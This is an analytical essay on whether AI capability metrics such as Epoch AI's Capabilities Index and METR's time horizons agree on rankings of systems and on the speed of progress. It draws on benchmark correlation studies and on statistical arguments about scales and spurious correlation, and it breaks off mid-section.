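# Do AI Progress Metrics Agree on Rankings, and Do They Agree on Speed?

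## What does it mean for two measures of AI progress to agree?

Researchers track AI progress by testing AI systems, scoring the results as a number, and watching how that number changes as new systems come out. A capability metric is any such number, such as a test score, an index built from many tests, or the length of the tasks a system can finish. A trend metric is a capability metric plotted against release date, and its slope measures the speed of progress. Most claims about speed concern the frontier, the systems that set a new best score when they came out.

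Much of the debate about AI progress in 2026 focuses on two trend metrics. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the time horizon, which measures a system's ability by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate.

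People often defend one metric of AI progress by saying that it agrees with another. This can mean that the two metrics rank systems in the same order, or that they imply the same rate of progress. Two metrics can agree on the order but not on the rate.

### Benchmarks and their ceilings

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. In practice, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule that turns a system's answers into a score, usually a percentage.

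Benchmark scores are hard to compare mainly because percentages stop at 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, when the best systems score so close to the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, would both probably ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Scores also fail to separate systems at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The usable range can be narrower than 0 to 100%, since blind guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and faulty questions can keep even a perfect system below 100%.

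A trend line drawn through the scores of one benchmark will therefore flatten sooner or later, whether or not the systems have stopped improving.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gets round the ceiling by joining many benchmarks together. Its core is one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher.

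The slope measures discrimination, which is how sharply success rises as a system becomes more able. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 points), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150 points, α(C − D) is about 0.37 on WeirdML and 0.97 on ARC-AGI, which the S-curve converts to expected scores of 59% and 72%. A model must gain about 35 capability points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is therefore very informative about models close to its difficulty but nearly useless for others.

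Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the two models even though the old one never took the hard test. The researchers left release dates out of the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption about progress.

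The index has no maximum, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record score of 174 in November 2026. The index makes a strong simplification by using one number to represent everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues concede is not literally true.

### The time horizon

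METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people to complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names took 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-card code took 8 hours. When several people succeeded at a task, the researchers used the geometric mean of their times as its length.

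AI systems then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For every system the researchers fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human task time:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

This equation has the same form as the ECI equation, with task length, t, in place of difficulty and h in place of capability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of task length counts as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long humans take to complete the task.

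The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, roughly a quarter as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a system can run by itself for two hours. It also does not mean the system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

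Tasks can be any length, so the metric has no theoretical ceiling, but in practice it is limited because someone must build and time the long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR later flagged any measurement above 16 hours on its enlarged suite as unreliable.

Speed here is usually given as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024.

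### What kind of number is it?

The arithmetic that a number supports depends on its scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which show that second place beat third but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. The step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10° because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so four metres is twice as long as two metres.

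Claims about the size or pace of progress need at least an interval scale, on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) treats this requirement as the central problem of the field, arguing that we need such a scale to call a new model a big leap and that no good one exists for AI.

Epoch AI intends the ECI to be an interval scale. According to its *FAQ*, a 10-point jump from 100 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, because the predicted scores don't change if the same constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if both are divided by some factor and the slopes are multiplied by it. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

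It would be a mistake, then, to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the percentage depends on the scale. On the scale that Ho and colleagues originally used, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97, a gap of 46% or 35%. A deeper worry is that the equal steps depend on the assumed S-curve. If one stretched the scale unevenly and changed the curve to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same.

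Time horizons are measured in hours, which form a ratio scale of task duration but not necessarily of ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

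### Two kinds of evidence that a measure is sound

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Most of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from two papers published in the 1950s.

In a 1955 paper on construct validity, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described predictive validity as one of the established ways to check a test. The investigator gives the test, waits for the outcome of interest, and sees whether the scores predicted it. For example, a university might compare entrance exam scores with grades a year later. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity (2026)* frames the question as whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

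In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out convergent validity, the idea that a measure gains support when it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Preferably, those measures use a different method, since measures that share a format can agree because of the format. Desai and colleagues ran 53 AI models through 56 benchmarks and found cases where benchmarks with similar designs correlated more strongly than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept.

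Convergent evidence is much easier to get than predictive evidence, because the test scores already exist. People who cite agreement between AI metrics nearly always rely on convergent evidence, and much of it concerns only rankings. Desai and colleagues, for example, compared rankings instead of scores, using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 whenever two lists put the same items in the same order, no matter how much the gaps between items differ.

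### Four kinds of agreement

A hypothetical example shows how little we learn from metrics ranking AI systems in the same order. Five systems come out six months apart and are scored on three metrics. Metric A is an index in points, while B and C are time horizons in hours.

| System | Month of release | A (points) | B (hours) | C (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 1.20 |
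| 3 | 12 | 30 | 4 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 18 | 40 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 24 | 50 | 16 | 2.07 |

**Same order.** All three metrics rank the systems identically, and Spearman's correlation is a perfect 1 for every pair.

Two measures can agree by giving the **same value in a shared unit**. B and C are both in hours, so we can compare them directly. They are equal for system 1, but by system 5, B is nearly eight times C. Metric A has no unit in common with either, so comparing it with them requires a conversion. We say that metrics agree in levels if they rank systems the same way or give them consistent scores.

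**Same growth rate.** Two metrics agree on growth rate if, put in a common unit, they imply the same rate of progress over the same period. B doubles with every release, or every 6 months. C grows by 20% per release, so it takes log 2 / log 1.2 ≈ 3.8 releases to double, or about 23 months. B and C always agree on which system is best, but B implies that AI is improving almost four times as fast as C does.

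Metrics can also grow at the same rate while their values differ. If every figure in column B were divided by four, the new values would all differ from B's but would still double every 6 months. A fixed factor between two metrics at every date is called a constant offset. METR's 50% and 80% horizons are close to a real example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two values were about a factor of four apart, yet Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 and 213 days for the two horizons.

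A gains 10 points per release, and each 10-point gain comes with one doubling of B and a 20% rise in C. A therefore matches both metrics perfectly and can't help us choose between them. An index that rises in a straight line has no doubling time of its own. It gets one only through a conversion, such as Epoch AI's remark that 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched.

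**Same acceleration.** Acceleration is a change in the growth rate. Suppose a sixth system arrives at month 30 and scores 64 hours on B and 2.99 on C. Over the last six months, B has quadrupled and C has grown by 44%, whereas B used to double and C used to grow by 20% in the same amount of time. Both growth rates, measured in doublings per month, have doubled, so the measures agree on acceleration. They still disagree on speed, since B now doubles every 3 months and C about every 11.

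Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale. The gains in column B are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, which looks like acceleration from the start, but measured in doublings, B moves at a constant pace until the sixth system.

All three columns in the table rise with release date, and any two metrics that rise over time will appear to agree. Date adjustment removes the part of each score that release date predicts before comparing the metrics. Here it would leave nothing to compare, because release date exactly predicts A and the logarithms of B and C. A better test would need systems that did unusually well or badly for their release date.

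### Which claims need which agreement?

To agree that X is better than Y, two metrics only need to rank them in the same order. They can fail to do even that when they cover different skills. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch AI's version for software engineering. Bogaart and colleagues later gave a 99% probability that Astra was the more capable model. That figure is about the general index, and a programmer choosing between the two models might reasonably care more about the software scores.

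"AI can now do a day's work" is a claim about a number of hours, so two metrics both support it only if their hours match. How much work fits in a day also depends on who does it. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project, and experienced staff would often be quicker.

Two measures agree on a forecast such as "AI will be doing month-long tasks by a given date" only if they have the same growth rate as well as similar starting values. If we count a working month as 167 hours and extend the two horizon columns from system 5, B reaches one month in under two years and C in about twelve years.

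News reports often claim more than the metrics support. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's finding as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the finding was that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled. "Twice as good" requires a ratio scale of ability, and neither the ECI nor the time horizon provides one.

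"Progress is twice as fast as it used to be" is a claim about acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Such a claim compares a metric with its own past, so the unit cancels out. This is why Epoch AI can call the absolute slope of the ECI meaningless and still interpret a change in slope as faster or slower progress. The comparison does require that a step on the scale represent the same amount of progress before and after the change. Two metrics that both show a doubling of speed may still imply dates years apart for when AI will reach a given level.

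## How closely do AI metrics agree on which systems are better?

AI benchmarks mostly agree on which systems are better. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding too, and an index that combines many tests ranks models in much the same order as the separate tests do. But the measured agreement overstates how well the tests would agree on today's leading systems, because most comparisons include models released years apart, which almost any test can distinguish.

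### Correlations between benchmarks

To measure how closely benchmarks agree, Epoch AI took a set from its public collection of scores in which every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common, and computed Spearman's rank correlation for each pair. Rank correlation is suitable here because scores bunch up near the top and bottom of a test, which makes the relationship between two tests nonlinear even when they rank models identically.

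The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's write-up swaps the last two figures in one place, and gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15. Epoch AI's shorter summary of the analysis, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, confirms 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, and gives the number of benchmarks as 15.

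A rank correlation can be converted into the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order. Unrelated benchmarks would agree on half of all pairs. If ability roughly follows a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 means agreement on about 75% of pairs, 0.73 means 77%, and 0.79 means 80%. Sharing a subject therefore makes little difference, and two tests of the same subject still disagree on about one pair in five.

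Some of these correlations rest on very few models. Two unrelated tests with five models in common would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The median over about a hundred pairs is steadier than the correlation for any single pair, but Epoch AI also warns of selection bias in which models have scores on which tests.

Individual pairs of tests can agree much more closely. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Among its general reasoning tests, DROP and BBH agreed most closely, with a tau of 0.85. They ranked more than 92% of model pairs in the same order.

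### Why the ECI agrees so well with its own benchmarks

When Epoch AI compared each benchmark with the ECI instead of with other benchmarks, the median correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.90, with individual correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Any index would produce much of this rise, so the higher median is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

Each benchmark is an ingredient of the index, so we are partly comparing the benchmark with itself. If we averaged ten completely unrelated tests, the average would still correlate at about 0.32 with each of them. Averaging also cancels out the quirks of individual tests, which brings the index closer to whatever the tests have in common. For k equally weighted tests that all correlate with one another at r, the correlation between one test and the average of them all is

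√((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

With 15 tests and r = 0.73, a test's correlation with the average is 0.86, or 0.84 if the average leaves that test out. The ECI isn't a plain average, and it draws on more benchmarks than these 15, but the example shows that we should expect a correlation close to 0.90 once we know that the benchmarks correlate at 0.73, so the higher figure adds little new evidence.

A fairer check compares an index with a separate measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted its own capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores to study AI prices. The scale's rank correlation with the ECI was 0.93 across 504 models, but the two aren't independent because Zhu took the scores from Epoch AI's collection.

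Zhu also compared the scale with LMArena, a site where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The correlation was 0.70 across 69 models. That is decent agreement between two very different methods, and probably the most useful of these figures as convergent evidence. A model's release date correlated more strongly with its place on Zhu's scale, at 0.88. That figure covers 757 models, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but it suggests how much of a model's rank we could guess from its release date alone.

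### Do tests with the same label agree more?

If a coding test agrees with a mathematics test almost as well as two mathematics tests agree with each other, the labels "coding" and "mathematics" may not mean much. The study of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues examined both convergent validity and discriminant validity, meaning whether tests of different concepts agree less than tests of the same concept.

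The researchers labelled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. Seventeen tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. Across the 53 models, they then compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks that shared a label with the average between benchmarks that didn't. Because they collected the scores themselves, their data avoid most of the patchy coverage that weakens Epoch AI's figures.

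The main analysis excludes eight benchmarks because their rankings were unreliable. Four, including BoolQ and IMDB, had saturated, with the best model scoring barely higher than the median one. On the other four, including WikiFact and bAbI, models lost marks for the format of their answers. For instance, the bAbI prompt called for a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

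After the researchers excluded summarization, which differed from the other capability tests, tests with different labels agreed as well as tests with the same label. This supports Epoch AI's finding that subject matters little and, if anything, suggests that it matters even less.

Safety tests agreed much less. The average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 lower than for capability tests, and many pairs of tests for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Two of the bias tests may not measure bias at all:

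- BBQ-accuracy ranked models more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests. Many of its questions describe an ambiguous situation in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get these wrong through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice.
- DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, tracked knowledge tests more closely than bias tests. A model that knows more about real inequalities may show larger gaps between groups in its answers.

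The weak agreement among safety tests shows that AI tests don't agree automatically, so the agreement among capability tests is a real finding that needs an explanation. The safety tests may still be good, since a word like "bias" can cover several different things.

Scoring may be part of the explanation. Across the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same scoring format, such as grading by another AI model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did.

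### How release date inflates agreement

Two metrics can agree strongly just because both rise over time. Suppose two tests rank ten models, five from 2019 and five from 2025, and each test puts every newer model above every older one but otherwise ranks them at random. The tests share only the gap between generations, yet their rank correlation will average 0.76, which is higher than Epoch AI's median.

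Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested can affect the correlations in its own data. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement, so a low correlation might reflect its narrow range of models rather than anything unusual about the test. Epoch AI thinks the wide date range helps explain the high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, even though current models do differ on both.

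The same factor may have raised the correlations behind Zhu's price scale. The ten benchmarks that link the scale have a median correlation of 0.81, somewhat above Epoch AI's 0.73. Zhu selected them partly because each had at least ten scores from models on either side of July 2024, so their scores span two generations of models.

In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks is associated with release date. Zhu used Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which in July 2026 had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The rank correlations between the benchmarks averaged 0.79.

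Zhu then used factor analysis to find hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The strongest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. A curve based on release date alone explained about half the variation in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu then adjusted each benchmark's scores for date using a fitted straight line and repeated the factor analysis. The strongest factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%.

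The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. The result also narrowly missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. However, the drop was 24.1 points when Zhu counted each underlying model once instead of including several settings of the same model.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller dataset of 19 models and five older benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing the effect of release date cut the share of variance explained by a single component from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, so the benchmarks still agreed fairly well about which models were good for their age.

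Date adjustment removes the part of the scores that tracks release date. As Zhu points out, that part includes real progress, because developers build newer models with better data, algorithms and training methods. If every test ranks the models of 2026 above those of 2023, the obvious explanation is that the newer models are better. The adjustment still matters because that fact is easy to establish, so confirming it is only weak evidence that a new test is good.

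Model size, like release date, widens the range of models being compared. Zhu borrowed the idea of adjusting scores from Ryan Kearns, who had adjusted for size instead of date on a leaderboard of open models. According to Zhu, Kearns's adjustment lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

This makes one result from Desai and colleagues less reassuring. They split their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and nearly all their findings held in both groups, including that capability tests agree equally well across labels. But the open models in their sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so even within one period, some of the comparisons between models were easy.

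### How much agreement remains among systems released close together?

People choosing a model usually compare systems released within a few months of each other, and often only the best of those. There is little evidence on how well benchmarks agree in such comparisons. Krakauer divided models into four periods and, within each period, averaged the correlations between four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval).

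| Period | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 |

Agreement was very high in the second period, so a narrow window doesn't always lower it. The models of that year still differed a great deal in overall ability. The lowest correlation, 0.43, is for the most recent models and would mean agreement on only about 64% of pairs. Krakauer connects it with the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which were especially strong on hard mathematics and science. But the figure comes from four models and four tests that were already close to saturation, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

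Contemporary models also have different strengths because their developers have different priorities. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half the variance in the scores behind the ECI. A much weaker component, on the border of statistical significance, separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which swapped places between the general ECI and the software version, may be a recent example of this difference.

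Epoch AI considers two explanations for why the metrics rank systems so similarly. One underlying ability may improve performance on unrelated tasks, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Existing scores look much the same either way. Testing systems on an unusual task that no developer had trained for could help distinguish the explanations, because the usual ranking should carry over if there is one underlying ability but might not if there are many.

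Using more benchmarks helps rank models that are close together. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested this on pairs of recent models that sat within three places of each other in the upper half of a leaderboard. The researchers held out one benchmark at a time and checked whether a ranking built from the others put each pair in the same order as the held-out benchmark did. Across 209 comparisons, agreement improved as they added more scores to the ranking.

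However, more scores don't make rankings reliable when a test has become too easy. The same researchers looked at pairs of models that both answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly, with scores that differed by one answer. Some of those pairs ranked in the opposite order in the other half of the data.

High rank agreement means that metrics put systems in a similar order, which is useful to a buyer. A general index is a good way to rule out models that are a generation behind, since nearly any other capability test would rule them out too. It is much less useful for choosing between two current leaders. For that choice, a buyer would do better to look at several tests that resemble the intended work and treat a gap of about a point as a tie.

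Agreement on which systems are better is less useful to forecasters, because every rank correlation reported here would be the same if each new model had improved on the last by twice as much.

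## Why can metrics rank systems alike and still imply different speeds?

A ranking shows which system is ahead, but speed depends on how far ahead it is. Two metrics can rank systems the same way and imply different speeds because the gap between the same two systems can be large on one scale and small on the other. Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, doesn't reveal this difference, and it is high for almost any two metrics that both rise over time. Measurement errors too small to change a ranking can also badly distort an estimate of speed.

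### Stretching the scale

Suppose a metric x rises in a straight line with release date t, so that x = a + bt and its speed is b. Now replace every score with f(x), where f is any function that gives a bigger output for a bigger input. Mathematicians call this an order-preserving, or monotonic, transformation. No two systems change places, but by the chain rule of calculus the speed becomes

speed of f(x) = f′(x) × b

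Here f′(x) is the steepness of f at score x. It can be any positive number and can vary from one score to the next. The table shows five systems released a year apart, scored on x and on two transformations of x.

| Year | x | 2^x | √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |

Progress is steady on x, explosive on 2^x and slowing on √x, although the systems and their order are the same in every column.

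The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but much of this contrast may come from the choice of vertical axis. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the two graphs are essentially the same, with the vertical axis transformed. One piece of evidence is that a system's time horizon grows roughly exponentially with its total score on METR's tasks, so each equal rise in the score multiplies the horizon by about the same factor. The same test results would therefore look much less dramatic plotted as total scores than as hours.

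### Do AI metrics have equal steps?

To choose between such pictures, we would need to know which scale has equal steps of ability, and Lewis thinks that none does. We use a score to infer the skill that the test measures, and then use that skill to infer the broader ability we care about. Rankings carry over even when these links are loose, but the sizes of differences carry over only if both links are close to laws of nature. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

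Lewis compares a benchmark to a funhouse mirror, an image borrowed from an earlier post by Vaintrob. A benchmark can keep systems in the right order while stretching some gaps between them and shrinking others, and the distortion depends on the type of work. For an autopilot, going from 99% to 99.99% of control inputs correct may matter more than all the progress before it. For a system that attempts scientific breakthroughs, reaching a 1% success rate would be the transformative step.

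Epoch AI designed the ECI to have equal steps, but Lewis attributes them to the S-shaped logistic curve that converts capability into expected scores. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Under the logistic curve, progress is steady because each model is about one unit more capable than the last. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the gains would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and progress would be slowing.

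We can't tell from the scores which curve is right, because stretching the scale unevenly and changing the curve to match leaves every prediction the same. We can rule out such a stretch only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape, apart from being shifted or stretched as a whole. Lewis doubts this because real benchmarks follow an S-curve only approximately. Statisticians can drop the assumption by using Mokken scaling, but that recovers only an order.

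Lewis concedes that the choice of curve affects details more than the broad picture, because models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks on the index. But this correlation gives little reassurance about speed, because rank is a poor measure of it. Suppose a company has the next leading model ready. Releasing it in one go raises the top rank by 1, while releasing a hundred slightly improved versions along the way raises the top rank by 100 in the same period, even though AI ends up equally capable.

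The choice of tests causes a similar problem. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed and each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at the same pace. The ECI's equation can correct for this through each benchmark's slope, but only if the assumption about the curves holds. Lewis suggests that such a shared artefact could explain why both the ECI and time horizons appeared to speed up in 2024.

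### What natural units can settle

Defenders of AI metrics can reply that some scales have natural units. Time horizons, for example, can be measured in hours, which are the same length for every system, and a time horizon of zero means no time at all.

Odds of winning are another example. In the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for games and for votes between chatbots, each player has a strength s, and

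probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale. The Elo ratings used in chess are a logarithm of strength, so a 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning at any level.

Even when a metric has a natural unit, as chess ratings do, the same progress can be described as linear or exponential. A player who gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but the player's strength grows exponentially, by a factor of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, each year. Both descriptions are correct and have a definite meaning because of the natural unit, but neither gives the single correct speed of improvement at chess.

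Lewis accepts that these units are real but objects to what people infer from them. Being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it, but most work has no opponent. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding. Time horizons, measured in hours, have the same problem. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. The same absurd conclusion follows whenever a new version more than doubles the horizon of the last one.

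I think both sides are right about different claims. We can forecast when AI will complete 40-hour tasks of the kind METR uses by extrapolating the trend in hours, whether or not hours are proportional to ability. But to say that AI ability itself is growing exponentially, we would need a scale that measures ability in equal steps, and nobody has shown that one exists.

### A correlation doesn't depend on units

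Even two metrics in the same unit can correlate perfectly and rise at different speeds. The standard (Pearson) correlation is

r = covariance(x, y) / (s_x × s_y)

where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If we multiply every y by 4, the covariance and s_y both become four times as large, and r stays the same.

The missing information is in the slope of one metric against the other:

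slope of y on x = r × s_y / s_x

Suppose that over two years one time-horizon metric reaches a cumulative 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings, while another reaches 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their correlation is 1, but the first doubles every six months and the second every two years, so the slope of the first on the second is 4. If two metrics share a unit and grow at the same speed, this slope is 1. Researchers who want to show that metrics agree on speed should therefore report the slope and test whether its difference from 1 could be due to chance.

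A high correlation can also hide the difference between steady and exponential growth. The series 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 rises by 10 at each step, while the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 doubles. Their correlation is still 0.93, which most people would read as excellent agreement.

### Any two rising series will correlate

Statisticians have known for a century that quantities that drift over time can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. Yule considered the relationship nonsense, even though by the ordinary test the odds against such a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one.

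The ordinary test failed because it treats each year's figure as independent of the others. Both series fell fairly steadily, so each figure was close to the one before, and the 46 years of data contained much less evidence than 46 independent observations would have.

Yule showed that a short stretch of data can give a misleading correlation, using two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle, their correlation is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 if both are moving in the same direction and −1 if they are not. Across short stretches chosen at random, the most common correlations were those furthest from the true value of zero. AI researchers similarly have only a few years of data, in which most capability metrics have gone up.

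Unrelated series can appear related even when neither has a built-in direction. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard test for a relationship, which should have given a false positive 5% of the time, gave one about three-quarters of the time. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the false positive rate reached 96%. Analysing step-to-step changes instead of values lowered the rate to between 2% and 10%.

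Real data can behave the same way. Granger and Newbold cite an analysis of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 in which two economic variables explained 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but none of the variation in its yearly changes. In a teaching example from *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, US income per person explains 94% of the variation in attendance at American League baseball games, but only 0.5% of the variation in its changes.

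AI metrics differ from Yule's marriages and deaths because they have a good reason to rise together: newer systems really are better. Their correlation isn't nonsense, but it still tells us almost nothing about whether they rise equally fast. To see why, suppose that two metrics depend on release date t and on nothing else they share:

x = β₁t + noise, with standard deviation σ₁

y = β₂t + noise, with standard deviation σ₂

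The slopes β₁ and β₂ are the two speeds. Let V be the variance of the release dates, which grows as the systems come from a wider range of dates. The two noises are unrelated to each other and to the date, so the covariance of x and y comes entirely from the shared trend and equals β₁β₂V. The variance of x is β₁²V + σ₁², and the variance of y is β₂²V + σ₂². Putting these into the formula for a correlation gives

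r = β₁β₂V / √((β₁²V + σ₁²)(β₂²V + σ₂²))

As V grows, the noise terms matter less and less, and r approaches 1 for any two positive slopes.

Take slopes of 1 and 3 per year, with noise of 0.3 in each metric. If release dates are spread evenly over three years, V is 3²/12 = 0.75, and

r = 2.25 / √(0.84 × 6.84) ≈ 0.94

If the dates cover only six months, V falls to 0.021 and r to 0.36. One metric rises three times as fast as the other in both cases. The next table adds two more date ranges and a pair of metrics that rise at the same speed.

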